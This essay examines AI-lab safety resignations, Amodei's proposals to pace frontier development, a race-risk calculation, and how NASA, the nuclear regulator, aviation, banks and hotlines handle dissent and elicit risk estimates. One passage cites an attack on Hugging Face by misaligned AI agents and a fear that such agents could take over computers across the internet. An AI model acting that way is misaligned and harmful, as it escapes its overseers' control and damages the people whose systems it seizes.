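| Broken commitments | Leike, by implication | A company's promises compared with what it did |
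| Secrecy | Kokotajlo | Risk research that the company delayed or blocked |
| Private companies deciding alone | Coxon | Mostly a question of who should hold power, not of fact |

Employees who leave most often complain of haste, but their concern isn't always catastrophic risk. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 because she thought it had agreed too quickly to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). She wanted more deliberation about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports can also overstate a leaver's rank, as they did in her case. OpenAI said she was responsible for hardware and operations within its robotics division and did not run all of robotics, according to a correction in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*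 (2026).

Complaints about broken commitments go back years. Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic, show that he pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. The clause would have required OpenAI to stop competing with any company that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that company instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI closed, Amodei found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, Tech Brew reported. Anthropic now faces a similar charge because it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety framework in February 2026.

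Coxon's objection to private companies deciding alone is the hardest for an employer to address. Anthropic would still be a private company making the decision even if it gave its safety teams more computers, slowed its launches and kept every promise.

### Staff who stayed and spoke

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of his description and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who had said that senior staff worry more, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the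 internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The largest statement from people still inside the companies was "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter about pacing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that it had close to 1,400 by September.

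The letter asked for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Gold and her colleagues described it more strongly, as urging the government to regulate AI and slow it down.

The letter also had management's support. Amodei and other leaders signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses and took little risk. The signatures are good evidence that many staff and leaders want the industry to have a way to slow down, but they can't show how many employees would demand one if their leaders were opposed.

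### How the leaders answered

In July Altman said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favored voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it. But OpenAI told reporters the same week that it had started on August 28 to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Amodei (2026) went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet. He did not give any resignation as a reason.

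He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits, and the democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

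In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that the delay is substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

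These measures address several of the departing employees' complaints. The delay responds to haste, resident evaluators would make secrecy harder, and legislation would take some decisions away from private companies. However, the delay would probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

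Amodei still rejects the change that some critics want most, which is to stop or pause AI development. He wrote that doing so is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely.

### Should a careful company keep going?

Amodei and Coxon both think AI could be catastrophic and that companies are moving too fast. They disagree about whether a careful company should stay in the race to keep a less careful one from leading it. Amodei dislikes treating the odds of catastrophe as fixed, since they depend on how companies build AI. He argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

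This argument can hold even if the risk is very high. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with the careful company in the race and 25% without it. The company should then stay, although a 20% chance of catastrophe is terrible. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, so that the chance with it in the race is 27%, the company should leave, even if its own work is as careful as before.

To see where such figures might come from, suppose the careful company has a 50% chance of being the first to build the most dangerous systems, and the risk is 15% if it is first and 25% if a rival is. The overall risk is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25%, or 20%. Without the careful company, a rival is certain to be first, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety and adds 7 percentage points to the risk whoever is first. The overall risk becomes 0.5 × 22% + 0.5 ×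 32%, or 27%.

Amodei answers that rivals copy a successful company's good practices. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy after a few recruits do this. If copying lowers the rivals' risk by 5 points, the total falls to 24.5%, half a point lower than if the company left, so it should stay after all.

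| Effects of the careful company's presence | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| It might be first, and would be safer | 20% | 25% |
| It also makes everyone hurry | 27% | 25% |
| It also leads rivals to copy its safety practices | 24.5% | 25% |

In general, staying in the race lowers the total risk only if

p(r − c) + (1 − p)d > s

where p is the chance that the careful company is first, c is the risk if it is, r is the risk if a rival is, d is how much copying lowers the rivals' risk, and s is the risk added by the extra speed. Two people could both give a p(doom) of about 25% and still disagree about whether to stay, because one thinks s is 2 points and the other thinks it is 10.

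No one can observe a world without Anthropic, so d and s are even harder to estimate than p(doom). Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the company's record supports its strategy. His story about recruits is some evidence of copying, though he has more reason than anyone to believe it. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't cover the case in which safe AI is possible but Anthropic's presence makes it less likely.

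The best argument for staying is that one company's departure would hardly slow the others. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic's rivals would soon reach the same capabilities without it. Anthropic would also lose its influence over them. Amodei argues, too, that current models are the best source of insight into how to build AI well. But a narrow lead also weakens the case for staying, because a careful company that is three months ahead has only three months for extra safety work before a rival overtakes it.

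The best argument for stopping is that every company can give the same reason to continue. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each believe that the others are more reckless, all three will keep racing, even if each would prefer that all three slow down. Signers of the July letter acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. This is a reason to change the rules for everyone, an option people overlook if they only compare one company staying in the race with it leaving.

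Lifland proposes such an alternative. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

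Suppose a deal would cut the risk to 5%, while a failed attempt would leave it at 27%. Attempting the deal would then bring the overall risk below Amodei's 20% only if it had at least a 32% chance of success. Someone who thinks China would never agree could share all of Lifland's fears about alignment and still side with Amodei.

The argument also doesn't show whether a particular person should work at Anthropic. Losing a pretraining researcher such as Coxon may slow the company slightly, while losing a safety researcher such as Hubinger may make its models slightly less safe. So someone who thinks Anthropic should exist could think Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay.

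### What a resignation can prove

People who resign don't represent the staff as a whole. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers think the company is reckless, and half of those 20 quit. A journalist who interviews the 10 leavers will find that all of them are alarmed, while someone who surveys the 90 who remain will find that only 11% are alarmed. That share has fallen from 20% only because people left, so the drop doesn't show that the company has become safer.

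OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to go public, OpenAI reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares therefore have a strong financial incentive to believe that their company is behaving well, or at least to put off leaving. Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, as Camarda seems to have been about Artemis II's reentry path.

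The attention a post gets is even weaker evidence. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar one and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had prepared an audience for Coxon, and notes that a claim can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true.

What the departing employee was able to see matters more. After a group of current and former OpenAI employees published a warning in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that skeptics would complain about a lack of compelling evidence. Robinson's complaint has stronger evidence behind it, because he helped write the company's safety rules and could point to a failure that the company had publicly acknowledged. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and his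 main fear was that it would cut corners in the future. Outside evaluators working in the company could eventually report whether it does.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A series like this can reveal more than a single departure, because one employee's unhappiness can't easily explain all three closures. But closing a safety team doesn't always mean doing less safety work, since a company might move the researchers into product teams to give them more influence.

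Counting departures can also mislead, because people leave for different reasons and not always by choice. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. A more useful test would compare how often safety researchers quit with how often other researchers with similar pay and length of service do. A company could do this with its payroll records.

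## Which channels for dissent have worked?

Employees who disagree with their leaders about a risk need a way to say so before they resign. Organizations outside AI have tried several channels. NASA staff can take a disagreement up the management chain, and staff at the US nuclear regulator can ask for a panel to review theirs. Pilots report mistakes in confidence to an outside agency, banks appoint senior risk officers, and many companies run hotlines. There is some evidence on each, but only the research on banks comes close to showing that a channel reduced losses.

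### Formal dissent at NASA

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority independent of the shuttle program, with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly, so that it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain that NASA first planned to copy a US Navy submarine safety program but later settled on three separate chains of command, for program managers, engineers and safety specialists.

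NASA also set up a formal process for technical dissent, open to anyone regardless of seniority. Under NASA's current rules, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it fully or raise a Formal Dissent, which goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint memo with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Management must document its decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. This process would have given Rodney Rocha, who wrote an angry e-mail about Columbia's wing but never sent it, a formal way to raise his objection.

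NASA's technical authorities guide dissenters through the process. They must also agree before a program accepts a remaining safety risk. The program doesn't fund them, and managers outside it sign their performance reviews. But the separation isn't complete, because the program manager has to agree to the appointment of the program's chief technical authority for engineering. A manager can also "proceed at risk" while a dissent is pending, as long as the next level up knows.

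A formal dissent process takes time, but disagreements can last longer without one. Hyde and colleagues describe a problem that NASA staff call "churn". Most often, people keep arguing about a risk after the program has accepted it, but nobody files the dissent that would force a final answer. Sometimes the threat of filing is enough to delay a decision.

### The launch of STS-121

In June 2006 NASA was preparing STS-121, its second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. On the first, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a wind deflector on the fuel tank, and NASA had since removed the deflectors. Engineers were still worried about the "ice-frost ramps", foam that covered 37 metal fittings on the tank. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. The piece that destroyed Columbia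 had weighed 1.67 pounds. A new ramp design had failed in a wind tunnel, so managers decided to keep the old one for at least the next few flights.

NASA's engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that their foam would probably cause catastrophic damage within about 100 flights. Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) reports that no shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. At the flight readiness review, the agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centers also considered the risk unacceptable.

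Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, attended the review and overruled them. He publicly disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating. He also argued that even severe damage would threaten the shuttle but not the crew, who could wait on the space station for a rescue flight. NASA had to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he was willing to put the program at risk to do it. He said he would not want the program to continue after another major accident.

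O'Connor and Scolese each added a handwritten note to the readiness certificate. They remained "no-go" but did not object to the flight because the crew had somewhere safe to wait. O'Connor thought the risk was "just barely" too high for the shuttle program to accept on its own authority, and he voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the top. He had no reason to appeal afterward because the official who would have heard the appeal was already in the room.

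The engineers' rating was compatible with a small risk on any one flight. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of catastrophic damage over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, or 11% over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned. If one in ten rescue attempts would have failed, the chance of losing the crew to ramp foam on a particular flight was about 1 in 1,400. But the one in ten is a guess, and a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a tough call.

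Discovery returned safely. Even someone who accepted the engineers' rating would have expected that, so the outcome doesn't show who was right about the ramps.

Unlike the managers who discussed Columbia's wing, Griffin had heard the objection in detail from the people who held it, and he gave reasons for rejecting it. The case is some evidence that formal dissent can improve communication, but a single launch can't show whether it makes spaceflight safer. Both dissenters also ran whole departments and reported to the top of the agency, so a junior engineer might not have got as far.

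### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has two formal procedures for dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to concur with it, and the official responsible for signing it must normally evaluate the objection before doing so. Once the agency has an established position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion about it. These opinions can address technical, legal and policy questions.

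*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison 2018), an internal review, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled employees' dissenting opinions. A senior manager, typically the head of an office or region, received the opinion and appointed a panel of three to study it. After the panel made its recommendation, the manager made a decision and explained the reasons. The employee could then appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The agency also accepted anonymous opinions.

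Few employees have used the procedure. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, and the agency had decided 24 of them. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The agency found this encouraging, but 15% of its roughly 4,000 employees would be about 600 people, more than 20 times the number of opinions filed in a decade.

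It's harder to find out how often an opinion changed anything, and Harrison gives no count. The NRC's tracking systems confirmed complaints about slowness but had no data on the other complaints. Many of the people interviewed agreed that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration also had no measure of how well their procedures worked, apart from staff surveys.

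A count of successful dissents would be of limited use because there are so few cases. If 6 of the 24 decisions had gone the dissenter's way, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. A count would also miss anyone who stayed silent. Harrison points out that a channel fails when someone with a good objection never raises it, as well as when reviewers wrongly reject it. If half the people with good objections filed them and reviewers accepted 60% of those, the success rate for good objections in the agency's files would be 60%, but the procedure would have caught only 30% of all good objections.

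Staff surveys suggest that fear keeps some people silent. In 2015, only 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. In response to another 2015 question, 20% said they had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Retaliation may still have been uncommon, since hundreds of people can hear about the same case.

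The evidence from people who filed is even thinner. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey of employees who had used the procedure, every response indicated that the person felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the agency, acknowledged that those responses might have come from one person. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that when a senator complained about retaliation that year, an NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had once filed a formal objection.

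Harrison also collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly thought the procedures took too much effort.

Recent reforms mainly address the managers' complaint. The ADVANCE Act (2024) directed the NRC to keep any delay proportionate to an objection's importance for safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also called for faster answers. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days, about six months, to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool will direct more effort to the issues most important for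 safety.

Dissenters also benefit from quick answers. In two trials of the new approach, both on objections to draft documents, the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days to answer instead of the usual 59. But screening issues by importance is risky, because the two sides often disagree about how important an issue is. NASA's managers would have given the foam strike on Columbia a low score, since they had decided on the second day that it wasn't a safety problem.

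### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report incidents or hazards. The FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it, because the FAA also punishes people who break its rules. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, the system was designed to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the reports and pass what they learn to the authorities and the industry.

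A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a waiver of penalties for people who file. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it.

*NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles) puts the number of reports the system receives at about 100,000 a year. The NRC's two procedures together handle about ten cases a year or fewer. Many more people work in aviation than at the NRC, but it's also much easier to report an incident in confidence than to challenge your own agency's official position under your name.

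That volume shows that people trust the system enough to use it, not that it prevents crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better cockpit warning systems and training over the same period. The reporting system covered the whole country from the start, so there is no similar group of American pilots without it to compare against. The trend in reports is also hard to interpret, because a doubling in reported near collisions could mean that pilots had twice as many or just that they reported a larger share of them.

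The system also isn't designed to settle disagreements. NASA (2017) describes it as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses, and states that it is not a whistleblowing or accountability system. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign usually isn't contradicting an executive, and no executive has to respond to the report.

### Risk officers in banks

A bank's lenders and traders can earn more by taking bigger risks, so many banks appoint a chief risk officer to limit those risks. The risk officer typically takes objections to the chief executive or the board. This channel is for the officer and their staff rather than for any employee with a concern.

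In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at each of the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. They based it on hand-collected information about how each bank organized its risk management, such as whether the chief risk officer was one of its best-paid executives.

In the final version of their study, published in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share performance and lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next. Restraint therefore doesn't seem to have reduced these banks' profits much.

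A cautious bank might both respect its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself at other times as well as with other banks, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution. They also allowed for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and for the possibility that a bank's past risk influenced its later controls.

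These checks make a causal explanation more plausible here than for the other channels, but they don't prove it. Suppose a bank hired a more cautious chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the riskiest loans at the same time. The index and the losses would be correlated even if the risk officer had no influence.

The study also measured the risk officer's standing, but not what the officer said or whether anyone listened. It could look for a connection between standing and losses because there were dozens of banks and losses were frequent enough to compare. The same comparison would be hard to make at NASA, which has only one human spaceflight program and very few fatal accidents.

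### Internal hotlines

Many companies let any employee report misconduct by phone or online, often through an outside vendor that passes the report to the company. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to deal with problems early, and that executives would often be wrong to take it as a sign that a company has more problems.

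Researchers analyzed data from NAVEX, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that they considered a company's system more active if more employees made reports, the reports contained more information and management followed up more often. A one standard deviation increase in activity, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*.

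The researchers found that companies with more active systems tended to be older and more profitable. Such companies may have better managers, who would have kept them out of court even without a hotline. The vendor also profits from the conclusion that companies should use hotlines more, although that doesn't make the data wrong.

Fewer lawsuits also don't necessarily mean less misconduct. A company that hears about harassment early might stop it, or might settle privately with the victim before a lawyer gets involved. The hotline reports also concern things like theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can often establish what happened. An engineer who thinks a risk is 1 in 50 when the company thinks it is 1 in 1,000 is not accusing anyone of misconduct, so a hotline's investigators may have nothing to investigate.

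The hotline study still gives executives reason to doubt that receiving no complaints is a good sign. Stubben and Welch found that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. Harrison likewise warned against judging the NRC's procedures by the number of objections, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

### What the designs have in common

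| Channel | Who can use it | Who receives the message | Who must answer | Does the evidence support a causal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's formal dissent | Any team member | Managers at least two levels up | Management, in writing | No, only individual cases |
| NRC's differing professional opinions | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, usually advised by a panel | That manager, with reasons | No, and Harrison gives no count of changed decisions |
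| Aviation reports (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | NASA's analysts | Nobody | No, high use but no comparison group |
| Bank risk officers | The risk officer and staff | Usually the chief executive or board | Varies by bank | Partly, because the study compares banks with themselves over time |
| Hotlines | Usually any employee | The vendor, then the company | Varies by company | No, better-run companies may use them more |

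Several of these designs give the person who hears or raises an objection some independence from the schedule. NASA's technical authorities have separate funding, and a bank's risk officer doesn't earn more by approving more loans. But someone who isn't harmed by delays may ask for too many of them, and outsiders may know less about the system than the people who work on it every day.

Naming a recipient for dissent prevents the kind of confusion that occurred during the Columbia flight, when requests for pictures went to people who were not the designated contact. But the recipient can become a bottleneck. At the NRC, panel members used to review dissenting opinions on top of their normal jobs, which was one reason cases took so long.

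Requiring managers to reply in writing makes it harder for them to ignore or misunderstand an objection. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* recommends a written memo because writing clarifies the issue. Writing a memo also takes time, which may run out before a launch, so NASA lets the two sides present an urgent dispute orally and write it up afterward.

Protecting people who speak up seems to matter most when the organization would otherwise punish them. The FAA's protection is unusually strong because the agency gives up the use of the reports as evidence. Engineers can also report anonymously, but then reviewers can't easily question them, and everyone on a small team may guess who they are.

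False alarms are much less disruptive if an objection must be answered but doesn't automatically stop work. NASA's rule that a manager may proceed at risk limits this disruption, but a launch could then go ahead before anyone has answered the objection.

Written rules also don't guarantee that people feel heard. NASA's dissent process was in force in 2024, but the specialists who doubted Starliner's thrusters, including the technical authorities, felt that program leaders were ignoring them. The Space Review reported that meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided how the crew would come home.

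NASA did not declare the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the agency's safety panel, said that such a declaration soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. According to NASA, the panel recommended in February 2026 that the agency make these declarations promptly, and it listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

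## How can a probability be collected from staff and passed up intact?

Hotlines and formal dissent processes carry complaints of misconduct or objections to a particular decision, not a group's estimate of the odds of a catastrophe. They also depend on someone deciding to speak, so they miss colleagues who share the speaker's worry but stay quiet, and colleagues who think the danger is small. Finding out what the whole group thinks the odds are requires asking everyone in it.

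### Feynman's poll

Richard Feynman collected probabilities from staff during the Challenger investigation. He had asked to meet engineers responsible for the shuttle's main engines without their managers, but managers came too, with a 123-page book of slides. After two hours the group had covered 20 pages. Feynman then gave four people a piece of paper each and asked them to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines.

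Feynman recalled that three engineers wrote about 1 in 200, in different technical terms. The fourth person, a middle manager named Lovingood who had trained as an engineer, wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA studied reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a figure, Lovingood said he was 100% confident. The engineers' jaws dropped, so they apparently hadn't known how far his estimate was from theirs. Lovingood then added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny amount, and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

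The poll worked because everyone answered the same question before hearing anyone else's answer. But the engineers had a manager in the room, and "fail" could have meant anything from an aborted mission to the death of the crew. Nobody explained their figure, and Feynman pointed out the gap between the answers and then returned to the slides. The three engineers may also have been repeating one internal study, which would make their agreement less impressive. The result itself is slightly uncertain, because Feynman's official appendix gives the Marshall engineers' estimate as 1 in 300.

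### Asking properly

Structured expert elicitation is a more careful way to collect such estimates. One method is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) note that natural resource managers mostly use informal and largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured ones improve judgments. An engineering organization could adapt the protocol as follows.

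The organizer starts by writing down the event and the period, such as "an engine failure destroys the shuttle on its next flight". This wording has to reach the staff unchanged. When Feynman asked NASA how well the booster seals' rubber sprang back in the cold, his question passed through several layers of staff. The answer described how the rubber recovered over hours, but he needed to know how it recovered within fractions of a second. Asking staff how capable a system is, as Anthropic did in a survey of its own staff, also won't produce a risk estimate.

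Next, someone outside the chain of command asks each person privately for a best estimate and a range. The decision maker answers the same question but keeps the answer sealed, so that nobody can adjust an estimate to match it. People find very small probabilities hard to judge, so the interviewer can ask for a comparison with something more familiar. The shuttle's main engines, for example, had roughly one serious failure for every 31 missions' worth of running time on a single engine. An engineer could start from that rate and judge how much rarer a failure that destroyed the shuttle would be.

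The organizer also collects reasons, preferably by talking to people. At the Kennedy Space Center, Feynman met workers who had noticed all kinds of problems with the boosters and had ideas for fixing them. They had to report their observations in writing, but many didn't know how to write a good memo.

The group then discusses the reasons without having to agree, and everyone answers again in private. Discussion can reveal a fact that only one person knew, but it can also let a confident speaker sway everyone else. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, found the research on this "confusing and often contradictory", with some researchers recommending discussion and others preferring to average the answers without it. Keeping both rounds of answers would at least show how much the discussion changed them.

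Finally, the organizer sends the decision maker one page with the number of people who answered, the middle estimate, the full range of estimates and the main reasons for the highest and lowest answers. Everyone who took part gets the same page at the same time. Managers in between can add comments but can't change the page, so they can't remove the uncertainty on the way up, as happened with the briefing about Columbia's wing.

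Polling staff on a regular schedule would help too. Feynman found that NASA discussed the seal problem only at flight readiness reviews, when people were already deciding whether to fly. The polls would also record how worried staff were before launches that went well, not just before disasters.

### Four answers, two averages

Suppose this procedure had produced the four estimates of main-engine failure in Feynman's appendix, from the manufacturer's engineers (1 in 10,000), Marshall's engineers (1 in 300), NASA management (1 in 100,000) and the outside consultant (about 1.5 in 100). An executive who wants a single number could take the arithmetic mean, which adds the estimates and divides by four:

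(0.0001 + 0.00333 + 0.00001 + 0.015) / 4 = 0.0046, or about 1 in 217

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

(0.0001 × 0.00333 × 0.00001 × 0.015)^(1/4) = 0.00047, or about 1 in 2,100

The choice of average changes the answer about tenfold. If NASA had set a limit of 1 in 500 for engine failures, the shuttle would have exceeded it under one average and easily met it under the other.

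The arithmetic mean is reasonable if one of the four estimates is correct and the executive has no idea which. Each then has a 25% chance of being the true risk, and the chance of failure on the next flight is their average. The highest estimate, the consultant's, has great influence on this average because it accounts for 81% of the total.

The geometric mean is reasonable if all four are rough estimates of the same risk and people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Brothers defended it for a panel estimating how often pipes break in nuclear plants, where a few answers were several orders of magnitude above the rest. He thought the result should reflect the majority but make some allowance for the outliers, and that excessive caution could divert resources from better uses. But a person with an unusually high estimate may have seen something the others missed, and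 the geometric mean would then give too little weight to the most useful answer.

The finished study of pipe breaks had the same difficulty as the engine example. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, found that how they combined the answers affected the group's estimates more than anything else they varied, including a correction for overconfidence. They therefore declined to recommend one set of figures for every use.

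Sometimes neither average is right. Brothers describes weather forecasters who each give a 55% chance of rain when the usual chance is 50%. If two of them have independent evidence, the combined probability is about 60%, and if ten do, it is nearly 90%. If several engineers are worried for unrelated reasons, the danger may be greater than any of them thinks. But if they all read the same test report, ten answers provide little more evidence than one.

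The shuttle's record is not enough to determine which average was closer to the true risk. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that was 54% if the risk per flight was 1 in 217, and 94% if it was 1 in 2,100.

Decision makers should therefore see all four estimates. The highest is 1,500 times the lowest, and an average hides that. An executive who sees them all can ask the consultant what looks so dangerous and ask management what calculation produced 1 in 100,000.

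### Testing the experts

Another solution is to give more weight to people who have shown they judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for this in the 1980s. Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organizer already knows or will soon learn. For example, a rocket engineer might predict how long a turbine will run on a test stand before inspectors find a crack. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time.

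The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. An expert who always answers "between one second and ten years" will never be wrong but will get little weight.

Many experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. A senior title is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's probability estimate.

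*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts. It used most of the test questions in each study to weight the experts and the rest to check those weights. Weighted combinations scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result that good would be less than 1 in 5 million. Randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel shrank the differences between experts, so the better experts had not simply been lucky.

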